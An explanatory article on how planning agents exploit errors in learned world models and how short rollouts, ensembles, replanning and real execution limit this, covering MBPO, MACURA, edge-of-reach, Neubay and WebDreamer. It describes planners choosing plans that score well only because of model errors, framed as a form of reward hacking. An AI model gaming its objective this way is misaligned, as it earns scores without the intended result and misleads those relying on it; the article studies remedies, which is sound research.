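# Short horizons, replanning and real execution as limits on the exploitation of imagined outcomes

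## How planners come to exploit errors in imagined outcomes

A planning agent chooses an action by first predicting its consequences. A chess program can work these out from the rules of chess, but a robot arm or a program that shops on a website has no such rules, so engineers train a model, called a world model, to predict them. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, trace the idea to 1960s cognitive science and to control theory. They define a world model as one that gives a probability for the next H states, given the present state and a sequence of H actions. H, the number of steps the model imagines, is called the horizon, and one imagined sequence of states is called a rollout.

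The "state" can be almost anything, such as the joint angles of an arm, a list of numbers that a network extracts from an image (a latent state), a sentence about a web page, or the frames of a video. A world model may therefore be a small dynamics network, a latent predictor, a language model or a video generator. Hou and colleagues add the condition that the prediction must change with the action in the way the world would, as well as being plausible. A generator that produces a convincing kitchen whatever the robot does doesn't help decide what the robot should do.

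### The planning loop

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a web agent that runs a simple version of the loop. Given the current page, a language model proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing a word, then drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. If the horizon is longer than one step, it also proposes a next action on the imagined page and describes the result. The scorer, the function that rates an imagined outcome, is another call to a language model, which gives 1.0 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if the agent seems on track and 0 otherwise. The agent averages the scores over several rollouts of the same action, executes the action with the highest average, then observes the real page and begins again.

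In other systems, the scorer may be a reward model or a distance to a goal image, and a robot planner may imagine thousands of action sequences for a single decision. Some agents don't search when they act. They use imagined rollouts to train a policy, a function from situations to actions, and then follow it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that prediction errors affect the immediate choice in planning, but pass into the policy itself in imagined training.

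Consider an invented case. A shopping agent has to buy a particular kettle, and it has two plans of three steps each. Plan A succeeds in reality with probability 0.6, and the world model also puts it at 0.6. Plan B succeeds in reality with probability 0.1, but the world model puts it at 0.9, because at step three it invents a button that the real page does not have. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 0.9 with 0.6 and picks B, which cuts its real chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. An agent that looks one step ahead never gets as far as the button. It sees only the two first pages, which the scorer rates at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and it picks A. (It has found out nothing about the button, of course. Had the first pages scored the other way round, it would have picked B too.)

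Errors like the button also occur in real systems. When Gu and colleagues let WebDreamer imagine more than one step, the later steps used actions that looked helpful for the task but that the predicted page did not offer. The effect was less dramatic than in the kettle case. Rollouts from good and bad first actions all looked "somewhat correct", so the scorer was less able to tell them apart.

### Three faults behind a bad choice

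A bad choice can come from the world model, the scorer or the search, so it does not by itself show that the world model was wrong. In the kettle case, the world model was wrong. But even with a perfect world model, the scorer could cause the same bad choice by giving full marks to a correctly predicted basket with the wrong kettle in it. The search could also cause it: if the agent never proposes plan A, it cannot choose plan A, however accurate the world model and scorer are.

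In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) encountered all three faults in one set of simulated control tasks. The model fault appeared in a task where an arm has to pick up a cube. Their world model predicted that grasps which missed the cube would "magically" attach it to the arm, and they note that no improvement in search can fix that. They instead ran the planner in the task itself, retrained the world model on the resulting episodes, including failures, and then retrained the planner on the corrected model. This raised success from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another.

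The scorer fault appeared in a task with two rooms, where the agent must go through a doorway to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The usual scorer measures how far the predicted state is from the goal in the model's internal coordinates, and this distance was a poor guide to how many steps remained. With goals 100 steps away, a standard planner succeeded in 13.3% of trials using that distance and in 73.0% using a learned estimate of the remaining steps, with the same world model and search method. But the learned scorer made no gain with a second world model on the same task (49.3% against 52.0%), and it lowered the same planner's success from 98.7% to 88.0% when the task was to move an arm to a target.

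Sommer and Schilling also prove that even perfect prediction does not determine which goals are nearer in a world model's internal coordinates. Stretching those coordinates along one axis and adjusting the predictor to match keeps every prediction perfect, but it can make the nearer of two goals in different directions the farther one.

Results on the cube task illustrate the search fault, because only the planner varies while the model and the learned scorer stay fixed. MPPI, which averages many sampled action sequences weighted by their scores, reached 67.0%. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them, reached 80.0%. RP1, a planner that Sommer and Schilling trained, reached 92.7%. Doing nothing scores 56% on this task, so the differences are bigger than they look. Comparing the chosen plan's score with that of a known good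 plan helps to tell a search fault from a scoring fault.

### Why taking the maximum finds the errors

Suppose a world model's errors are small on average and fall evenly on both sides of the truth. For most purposes that is a good model. For a planner it may not be, because the planner acts only on the plan with the highest score. If the model underrates a plan, the plan loses the comparison, and the cost is at most a missed chance. If the model overrates a plan, the plan may win, and then the agent executes it. Errors that balance out over all plans therefore lean one way in the plan that the agent acts on, and comparing more plans gives the agent more chances to meet a large overestimate. (Decision analysts call the statistical part of this the optimizer's curse: the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.)

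Model exploitation means choosing an action because the world model's error makes its outcome look better than it would be. A planner can do this without any intent, simply by picking the action with the highest predicted value. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) used the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour that optimization has fitted to a model's errors.

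A low average error does little to stop a planner from exploiting a model's errors. Pham and Bera (2026) explain in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that accuracy on sampled inputs does not establish accuracy on the trajectories an optimizer selects, because the optimizer keeps moving towards sequences on which the error is favourable. In their example from Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, CEM found a plan with an imagined cost of 4.40, compared with 4.75 for the expert's own actions, even though the plan's largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. This is a single trace chosen as an illustration, and Pham and Bera do not claim that every optimized plan departs from the training data.

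*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a task in which the agent must get a ball into a cup. The planner often planned to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. This exploitation showed up as a gap between the predicted reward and the reward obtained.

This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without the intended result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes the connection by defining a learned model as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first does better in reality and the second does better in the model. The kettle plans meet this definition because A does better than B in reality (0.6 against 0.1) but worse in the model (0.6 against 0.9). The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, in which the world stays fixed and two reward functions rank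 the policies in opposite orders.

The paper then proves that every case of exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. The proof counts how often each policy, in the real world, reaches each state and takes each action there, giving later visits less weight. It then defines a new reward function that adds reward for the bad policy's visits and subtracts it for the good policy's. Under this function the bad policy scores higher in the real world, just as it did in the faulty model under the original reward. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on the agent's action and the policies ignore the state, a wrong reward can still mislead but a wrong belief about consequences has no effect. The result is somewhat modest, since the constructed reward reproduces one mistaken preference and not everything the faulty model gets wrong.

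A second, more discouraging theorem applies to any set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction, such as the set of all randomized policies. If a learned model does not rank these policies exactly as reality does, it will reverse the order of at least one pair, except in degenerate cases where every policy is worth the same. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and the reversal may be negligible.

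Imagined scores can also stop tracking real results over the course of a training run. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes an agent that learned a ten-hero battle game entirely inside a world model and then played the real game. During a period when its play collapsed, the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was at most 0.37 in absolute value, while kills and deaths in real games tracked wins closely (0.84 and 0.82). We can't tell from the correlations alone whether the policy was exploiting particular errors or the model had become a poor guide to the real game.

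### Compounding error

The invented button appears at step three because a world model's errors can build up over successive predictions. The model makes its first prediction from a real observation, but it makes each later one from the prediction before it. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) describes two sources of error that coexist from the second step onwards, an imperfect model and an inaccurate input. Their combined effect is called compounding error.

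If each step is predicted correctly with independent probability 0.9, the probability that all the steps are correct is 0.9³, or 0.73, for three steps and 0.35 for ten. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the same calculation for GPT-4 in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*. They found that GPT-4 predicted the next state of a text game correctly in at most 59.9% of the cases in which something changed. At that accuracy, the probability of predicting ten such steps correctly is less than 1%.

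GPT-4 is an old model, but single-step prediction is still far from solved. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, tested 20 language models on 1,632 single-step items, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% right. Where an action also changed objects that it did not name, the average over all 20 fell to 5.1%. These figures should not go into the same multiplication. The test isolates difficult skills, often with the deciding event many turns back, and an ordinary click on an ordinary page is easier. (The team works at Patronus AI, whose own world model took part and came nineteenth.)

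Gu and colleagues provide a rough check of the independence assumption, though each decision in their chains starts from a real page. With GPT-4o as the world model, the right action scored at least as high as every alternative in 80.85% of states, but this held in every state of a task for only 52.27% of tasks. Their test had 141 states in 44 tasks, about 3.2 per task. Independence would predict 0.8085 to the power of 3.2, or about 51% of tasks, which is close to the observed share.

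Prediction error can grow or shrink over the course of a rollout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, relates its growth to a factor L, the most by which one step can multiply the difference between two nearby states. If L is above 1, the error can grow roughly as L raised to the power of the horizon. If L is below 1, nearby states move closer together and old errors fade. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models and found that error grew exponentially in one and much more slowly in the other three. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and was then easy to predict.

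The pessimistic case looks closer to the truth for language models in complicated settings. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had language models predict games of Diplomacy, in which several players move at once, and fed each prediction back in as the next input. After five steps, most models had almost no exact matches. *PAN* (2025), which introduces a world model of that name, compared it with other systems over one to nine steps. All of them lost consistency, and some video generators deteriorated rapidly despite strong first-step scores.

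Compounding errors make long rollouts unreliable, and they become dangerous when a planner picks the rollout with the highest predicted score. Each further step is another place where an error can raise that score, and the planner selects the rollouts in which one did. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, and the designer will tolerate reversals of up to one point in the total. If the model's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than 0.01, the guarantee holds up to an effective horizon of 11 steps, where "effective" reflects that later rewards count for less. If they can be off by 0.1, it holds for about 4. The bound depends on the worst error over all states and actions, which nobody knows for a language model browsing the web.

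### Where the safeguards enter the loop

Five safeguards against exploitation act at different points in this loop. Short rollouts stop the model after a few steps, before its errors accumulate. Each plan can be scored over several imagined futures, so that one lucky rollout is not enough to give it a high score. After execution, the agent can replan by dropping the rest of its plan and making a new one from what it now observes. It can also compare that observation with what the model predicted. Finally, the agent can try actions for real and score what happened instead of an imagined outcome.

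## Training on short imagined rollouts that start from real states

A task may take a thousand steps, far more than a short rollout covers. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues separated rollout length from task length for agents that train a policy in imagination. Their agent imagines only k steps at a time, but it starts each rollout from a state it has really visited, early or late in the task, so that many short rollouts together cover the whole task. They call these branched rollouts. Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm of 1990 had already used branched rollouts of a single step. Later work on rollout length still starts from the 2019 algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO).

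### One cycle of MBPO

MBPO stores transitions in two replay buffers, one for real transitions and one for imagined ones. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

The cycle begins with the world model, an ensemble of seven neural networks. Each network learns from the real buffer to predict the next state and the reward, with a mean and a spread for each number it predicts. Each trains on its own random resample of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.

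The agent then takes one real action, adds the result to the real buffer, and imagines 400 rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state drawn at random from the real buffer. At each step, the current policy picks an action, and one of the seven networks, chosen at random, predicts the next state and reward. Choosing a new network at every step makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's mistake. After k steps the rollout stops, and its transitions go into the imagined buffer.

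Finally, the agent updates its policy 20 to 40 times on imagined transitions. MBPO does this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. The critic is a network that estimates the value of taking an action in a state, which is the total expected reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The actor is the policy itself, and SAC shifts it towards actions with high estimated values. The critic learns by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state. Its estimates therefore include rewards beyond the end of a k-step rollout, so the agent's foresight isn't limited to k steps.

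After every 1,000 real actions, the ensemble trains again on the enlarged buffer. With k at 15, a single real action leads to 6,000 imagined transitions. This made learning fast. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance SAC alone reached after 3 million. To test whether MBPO's extra updates explained the speed, Janner and colleagues also ran SAC alone on another robot task with as many updates per real step as MBPO makes. The extra updates helped only marginally.

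In the kettle case, suppose the shopping agent has already reached page two of plan B. A branched rollout can start there, so the world model predicts page three from the real page two instead of a predicted one. This removes the invented button if it came from an accumulation of small errors. If the model still predicts the button from the real page two, even a one-step rollout will contain it, and the agent can discover the error only by visiting page three. The real page three then enters the buffer, and the model trains on it.

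### What the bounds support

Janner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that improvement in imagination carries over to reality. Their bounds use the following quantities:

- η[π] is the return of a policy π in the real world, which means its expected total reward when each further step multiplies rewards by a discount γ between 0 and 1. η̂[π] is the return of the same policy in the world model.
- r_max is the largest reward that a single step can give.
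- ε_m is the model's error, measured on the states that the data-collecting policy visits. It is the average total variation distance between the predicted and the real probabilities for the next state and reward, at the time step where this average is worst. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
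- ε_π is the change in policy, meaning the total variation distance between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the data-collecting policy, in the state where they differ most.

Theorem 4.1 covers full-length rollouts:

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

If the imagined return rises by more than the sum of the two subtracted terms, the real return must rise as well. But the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so even a small model error produces a huge penalty.

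Theorem 4.2 covers branched rollouts. Here η_branch[π] is the return of a hybrid, in which the old policy acts in the real world up to the branch point and the new policy then acts in the model for k steps:

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2 r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1 − γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

Lengthening the rollout by one step subtracts γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) from the bracketed term and adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is at least twice as much. The bound is therefore tightest at k = 0, where the agent doesn't use the model at all. Janner and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to a pessimistic assumption that model error grows by 2ε_π as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, as if the model could not generalize.

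They then measured how fast it really grows. They trained a model on one policy's data, went on improving the policy without retraining the model, and tracked the model's error on each new policy. The error did rise as the policies diverged, but less steeply the more data the model had trained on. This justified a direct estimate of the model's error on the current policy, ε_m′, as ε_m plus ε_π times the measured slope. Theorem 4.3 uses this quantity:

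η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2 r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m′/(1 − γ)]

The bracket is simpler than it looks. Its first two terms share the factor γ^k ε_π, and γ/(1 − γ)² + 1/(1 − γ) equals 1/(1 − γ)², so the whole bracket reduces to

γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k ε_m′/(1 − γ)

The first term comes from starting in states that an outdated policy reached. It shrinks as the rollout gets longer, because the new policy then determines more of what happens. The second term comes from the model's errors and grows with every step. One more step lowers the total by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises it by ε_m′/(1 − γ), so it helps only while γ^k ε_π exceeds ε_m′. The first imagined step can help only if the slope that Janner and colleagues measured is below 1, but Theorem 4.2 in effect fixes that slope at 2.

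The table shows values calculated from the formula for γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1. They are illustrative, and Janner and colleagues do not report them.

| Model error ε_m′ | Best k | Penalty at the best k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 2,000 r_max |
| 0.09 | 11 | 1,989 r_max |
| 0.05 | 69 | 1,690 r_max |
| 0.01 | 230 | 658 r_max |

No policy can have a return above 100 r_max at this discount, so a guarantee that subtracts nearly 2,000 r_max is vacuous. In the second row, using the model improves the guarantee by about half a percent. Only the shape of the formula is informative. It shows that there is a best rollout length, which is very sensitive to how the model's error compares with the change in policy. A fall in model error from 0.09 to 0.05 makes the best rollout six times as long.

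Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MBPO's bound is for worlds with randomness, while the robot simulator in MBPO's experiments is deterministic. The mismatch is serious because the bound measures model error by total variation distance, which ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the true state. If the world always moves to one exact state and the model predicts a narrow bell curve around it, the distance is 1. The model error ε_m′ is then 1, and the best rollout length k under the bound is 0, however good the model is in practice.

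Fan and Ramadge also object that the formula favours very long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect, even though errors accumulate along a rollout. Their own bounds, which also cover deterministic worlds, grow with the expected length of the rollout, so they always favour short ones. This objection seems the weaker of the two, because a perfect model has no errors to accumulate. The theory does not settle whether long rollouts would be worth having with such a model. Fan and Ramadge ran no experiments.

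### Rollout length on Hopper

Janner and colleagues tested the rollout length k on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. The best schedule kept k at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then raised it steadily to 15 by step 100,000 as the model improved. Keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit, and they call this baseline "surprisingly difficult to beat". With k at 200, the agent learned less well, even though they judged the model accurate enough for rollouts of that length. With k at 500, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. They raised k to 25 for Ant and a simulated humanoid, and left it at 1 for Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

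So prediction accuracy alone did not determine the best rollout length. If it had, 200 steps would have done better. The experiment does not isolate the other factors.

Janner and colleagues also looked for the usual sign of exploitation, a policy that earns more in the model than in reality. They compared a trained Hopper policy's total rewards in the real simulator with those in many rollouts of the model and found the two highly correlated. In the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough, because short rollouts leave it few inaccuracies to rely on.

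That is decent evidence that MBPO's policies were not exploiting their models, but weaker evidence that short rollouts were the reason, because there is no such comparison for a policy trained on 500-step rollouts. The ensemble may also have helped, and Janner and colleagues attribute the protection to the combination of the ensemble and short rollouts.

### When one step adds nothing new

A year earlier, one-step rollouts had performed poorly in a different setting. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, allowed an agent 100 imagined transitions for every real step in six Atari games and varied the rollout length. The agent imagined 100 rollouts of one step, 33 of three, 10 of ten, two of fifty, or one of 100. It learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each joystick action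 from the screen.

In the first experiment, the world model was an exact copy of the game, so it made no errors. One-step rollouts still hardly helped, since a DQN that made 100 times as many updates on its real experience did about as well in every game but one. Of all the ways to use the budget, one-step rollouts were the worst in all six games. Longer rollouts clearly beat the extra updates and brought the agent close to a DQN with 100 times as much real experience. Holland and colleagues' explanation is that a single step from a familiar state produces little that the replay buffer doesn't already contain.

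They then replaced the perfect copy with a neural network trained to predict the next frame from recordings of trained agents. The two effects now worked in opposite directions, and medium lengths usually did best. In *Asterix*, the best choice was ten rollouts of ten steps. In *Space Invaders*, the model did badly at every length because it had trouble predicting bullets, which are small on the screen and decide the score. When the agent had to learn the model while it played, rollouts of more than one step were again best in every game except *Space Invaders*. But the agent consistently did better than the one given extra updates in only three of the six games.

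This seems to conflict with the MBPO results, where one-step rollouts gave most of the benefit and extra updates gave little. The different action spaces may explain this. A Hopper policy picks from a continuum of forces, so even a one-step rollout from an old state tries a new action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and the buffer may already show what most of them do. Neither paper tests this explanation.

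Whatever the reason, the Atari result shows a drawback of short rollouts that is largely hidden in the Hopper experiment. Short rollouts stay close to what the agent has already seen, which makes them safe but may also mean they teach it very little. Longer rollouts did help when the model was perfect, as the shape of the bound in Theorem 4.3 would suggest, although Holland and colleagues measured scores after a fixed amount of experience, not the gap between imagined and real returns.

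### Letting the model's uncertainty set the length

MBPO's schedule gives every rollout the same length at a given point in training. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, object that a world model is never equally accurate everywhere. It may be accurate for hundreds of steps along a path the agent has often taken, but useless after one step off it. A fixed length is therefore too short for some starting states and too long for others. Such schedules are also hard to choose in advance, because nobody knows how quickly the model will improve on a new task.

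MACURA, an algorithm by Frauenknecht and colleagues, keeps MBPO's ensemble and branched rollouts but decides at every imagined step whether to continue. It compares the predictions of each pair of networks, using both the predicted mean and spread, and averages the differences. The rollout ends when this average exceeds a threshold or the rollout reaches a maximum length. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that MACURA learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier methods of the MBPO family on the same kind of simulated robots.

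They also give a bound, in which the penalty depends on the worst model error inside the trusted region, not on an average over everything the agent has visited:

η[π] ≥ η̃[π] − 2 r_max Σ_t γ^t Σ_τ Δp

Here η and η̃ are the returns of rollouts in the real world and in the model from the same starting states. Δp is the largest total variation distance between the real and model dynamics in the region. The outer sum runs over the steps t of the rollout, and the inner sum over the steps τ from 0 to t, because errors at all earlier steps affect each state. With γ close to 1, the penalty therefore grows roughly with the square of the rollout's length. A lower threshold should shrink Δp and end rollouts sooner.

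There are two gaps between this bound and the algorithm. The proof requires both the imagined rollout and its real counterpart to stay inside the region, but the agent has access only to the imagined one, so Frauenknecht and colleagues have to assume that the two stay close. The algorithm also uses disagreement between the networks as a proxy for error. If all the networks have learned the same mistake, they agree and the rollout continues. This could happen with a shop whose pages all resemble the training data apart from one missing button.

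In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues applied a similar idea to DreamerV3, an agent that trains on rollouts in a latent space. Their agent imagines every rollout to its full length and removes the bad ones afterwards. Several small networks predict the embedding of the next observation (the output of the network that encodes what the agent sees), and their disagreement measures the uncertainty of each imagined step. The agent flags a step if its uncertainty is well above the running average for steps at the same depth, and it discards a rollout if too large a share of its steps are flagged. Comparing steps at the same depth allows for the normal growth of uncertainty over a rollout, so a rollout that reaches slightly unfamiliar states can be kept. But if the model is poor everywhere, the running average is high, and the filter keeps rollouts that a fixed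 threshold would discard.

In a driving simulator, after 100,000 training steps, Liu and colleagues' agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for plain DreamerV3. Its crashes were also more intense (3,064 against 2,449 on the simulator's measure). These results don't isolate the effect of the filter, because Liu and colleagues also reward the agent for seeking out states where the small networks disagree.

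### States at the edge of reach

So far, the reason given for keeping rollouts short has been the world model's errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those errors are gone. The paper is about offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try anything for real until training is over. Offline methods of the time used MBPO's recipe but added a penalty on imagined rewards wherever the world model seemed uncertain. Their designers reasoned that the agent could no longer discover the model's mistakes by acting, so it had to avoid the places where mistakes were likely.

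By that reasoning, a perfect model should be ideal, since it needs no penalty. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The score of MOBILE, the best of these methods at the time, fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one Hopper dataset and from 115.2 to 7.7 on one Walker2d dataset, where 100 is expert performance. On HalfCheetah, another running robot, the changes were much smaller, and one score rose slightly. All methods that rely on such a penalty become identical when the model is perfect, so they all share this failure.

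The cause is the way in which the critic learns from rollouts that stop early. For a transition from state s to state s′ under action a, with reward r, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where Q is the critic's estimate and π(s′) is the action that the policy would take next. The update changes the value at s and uses the value at s′ as it stands. Consider a state that some policy can reach at step k of a rollout but that no policy can reach any earlier. It appears in the data only as s′, never as s. The critic uses its value as a target and never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach.

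Suppose that the kettle agent's dataset contains only product pages, and that the order-confirmation page is always exactly two clicks away. With k = 2, every rollout that reaches the confirmation page ends there, so training never changes the arbitrary value that the critic starts with for that page. If that value is too high, the critic learns to overvalue the pages that lead there too. Even if the world model predicts every page correctly, the policy then learns to head for the confirmation page whatever is in the basket.

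This is closely related to model exploitation, because the policy again exploits an estimate that is too high. Here, however, the estimate comes from the critic, and shortening the rollout leaves it uncorrected.

Sims and colleagues support this diagnosis in two further ways. On the robot tasks, the critic's values exploded during training. Exploited model errors could explain this only if the imagined rewards were around 10⁸, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. They also built a toy world in which a point moves around a plane, with rollouts of 10 steps and full episodes of 30. Although the agent trained in the true dynamics, its values grew without limit and it ended up ignoring the reward. Inserting the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states, solved the problem completely. This is a very clean test of the cause, but it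 is possible only in a world simple enough for the correct values to be known.

Their practical remedy, RAVL, trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target. The estimates tend to differ for states whose values have never been updated, so the target is lower where caution is needed. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored 101.6 and 103.5 on the two datasets on which MOBILE had collapsed. With learned models it roughly matched the best earlier methods, without any penalty for model uncertainty.

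On this account, the uncertainty penalties in the earlier offline work succeeded perhaps mostly because a world model tends to be uncertain far from the dataset, which is also where the edge-of-reach states are. Sims and colleagues add that the learned models on these benchmarks are highly accurate. With worse models, both kinds of error could occur together, and the paper leaves open how to balance the remedies.

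An online agent such as MBPO can partly correct a critic's overestimates in a way that an offline agent cannot. If the critic overrates a state, the policy visits it, and the state enters the buffer of real data, from which later rollouts can start. Sims and colleagues did not study the online case, but this correction may be one reason MBPO could work with single-step rollouts.

### Long rollouts in offline learning

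If short rollouts make an agent depend on uncorrected values, longer ones should reduce the dependence. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, built an offline algorithm, Neubay, on this idea. After H imagined steps, the estimate for the starting state is a sum of imagined rewards plus γ^H times the critic's value for the last state. Suppose the critic overrates that last state by 100 points, and γ is 0.99. After one step the error contributes 99 points to the estimate. After 10 steps it still contributes 90, after 100 steps 37, and after 500 steps less than one. The longer the rollout, the more the estimate rests on the world model and the less on the critic. (A planner that adds a terminal value to its rollouts makes the same exchange.)

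Neubay drops the usual caution, so it has to limit overestimation in another way. Ni and colleagues explain why they want to drop it using the example of a two-armed slot machine and a dataset that covers only one arm, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty will always play the known arm. Neubay's agent trains on many models of the unknown arm, some better and some worse than the known one, and learns to try it briefly and then settle on whichever arm pays more. The agent loses a little if the unknown arm is bad and gains a lot if it is good.

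A model used for rollouts of several hundred steps must keep its predicted states from diverging. Each of Neubay's networks normalizes its internal features to a fixed size and then predicts the change in the state. This limits how far the state can move in one step, so a rollout can drift at most in proportion to its length. Without this normalization, the predicted states in one HalfCheetah test began to diverge after about ten steps. Neubay also uses an ensemble of 100 networks, compared with seven in MBPO, and keeps the same network for a whole rollout.

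A rollout ends when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, much as in MACURA, but its only length limit is the end of the episode. The default threshold is the ensemble's largest disagreement on the dataset. On nearly all the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

Lowering the threshold shortens the rollouts, and it made the results much worse. On 12 datasets for simulated robots, the average score was 80.1 with the default threshold. It fell to 69.6 when the threshold was set at the level that 99.9% of the dataset stays under, to 45.1 at the 99% level, and to 22.5 at the 90% level. Where performance collapsed, the critic's values had climbed far above what the policy could achieve, as the edge-of-reach account would predict. However, Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the default threshold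 and reused them for the lower ones, so the short-rollout variants may have scored higher with their own tuning.

The conflict with MBPO's 200-step result on Hopper is smaller than it seems. Janner and colleagues ran every rollout for 200 steps, regardless of the states it reached. Neubay uses a model designed for long rollouts, and its rollouts get that long only where the ensemble's predictions still agree. Neubay also can't collect new data to correct its critic, so stopping rollouts early can hurt it more.

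Results with long rollouts are mixed. Neubay had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. On the 12 robot datasets, it scored 80.1, against 83.6 for the best cautious method. It did well where the data came from poor policies or covered a fair range of behaviour, and poorly where the data were decent but narrow. In a set of maze tasks for a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best other model-based method. On one narrow Hopper dataset, it scored 54.2, and restoring the uncertainty penalty raised this to 105.8.

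## Looking one or two steps ahead with a language model as simulator

An agent can also use its world model when choosing an action, by imagining the outcome of each option before taking one. This is especially useful for web agents, because they can't take back a purchase or a sent email. A general language model can serve as the world model. It has been trained on enough text about websites to guess what a click will do, so nobody has to train a dynamics network for each site. Most of these agents look only a step or two ahead, partly because prediction errors accumulate.

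### One decision by WebDreamer

WebDreamer, a web agent by Gu and colleagues, makes each decision through a series of prompts to language models. Suppose the shopping agent is on a shop's home page and has to buy the kettle.

The agent first samples several candidate actions, such as typing the kettle's name into the search box, clicking "Kitchen", clicking "Garden" or opening the returns policy. Because the number of samples is fixed, some are irrelevant at steps where only one or two actions make sense. A model is therefore given a second prompt, for self-refinement, to remove candidates that are very unlikely to help. It should keep any action that might be useful later, but only one if that action is clearly the best.

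For each remaining candidate, the world model uses a screenshot of the page to predict what would change. For a click on "Kitchen", it might predict a list of kettles, toasters and pans. Gu and colleagues ask only for the changes because most of a page stays the same after a click, and writing out the whole page would give the model many more details to get wrong. When the horizon is two, the method simulates only one continuation for each candidate, so a poor imagined second click can make a good first click look bad.

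The scorer has only three grades. Hardly any action completes a task in a single step, so many candidates would tie at 0.5, the grade for "on track". To separate them, the agent samples several grades for each imagined trajectory and averages them. If four out of five grades are "on track" and one is "incorrect", the score is 0.4. Averaging smooths out variation between the grades but can't correct a wrong prediction, because all the grades are based on the same imagined text.

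### How much the imagined page helps

WebDreamer, using GPT-4o as the world model and a horizon of one step, completed 37.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on real websites. A reactive agent, which picks actions without simulating their outcomes, completed 26.0%.

To test whether that gain came simply from proposing several actions and thinking again, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer grade the actions alone. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but fell well short of WebDreamer, so the imagined pages gave the scorer information that it did not work out from the actions. Removing self-refinement also lowered performance, which Gu and colleagues attribute to noise from simulating irrelevant actions. That explanation fits the general problem with taking a maximum, because every extra candidate is another chance for a score that is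 too high.

WebDreamer's gain over a reactive agent depends on the model it uses as a simulator. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark with three locally hosted sites, the reactive agent completed 17.6% of tasks, and tree search with real actions completed 26.2%. WebDreamer completed 23.2% with GPT-4o as the simulator, but only 17.2% with Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model. After the smaller model was trained on 3.1 million web interactions, WebDreamer completed 21.9% with it.

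Oddly, the untrained small model had matched GPT-4o in the offline test of world models, where each helped the scorer pick the right action in 80.85% of states. This may be because the test counts ties as correct, so a world model that made every action look equally promising would score 100% despite being useless for planning.

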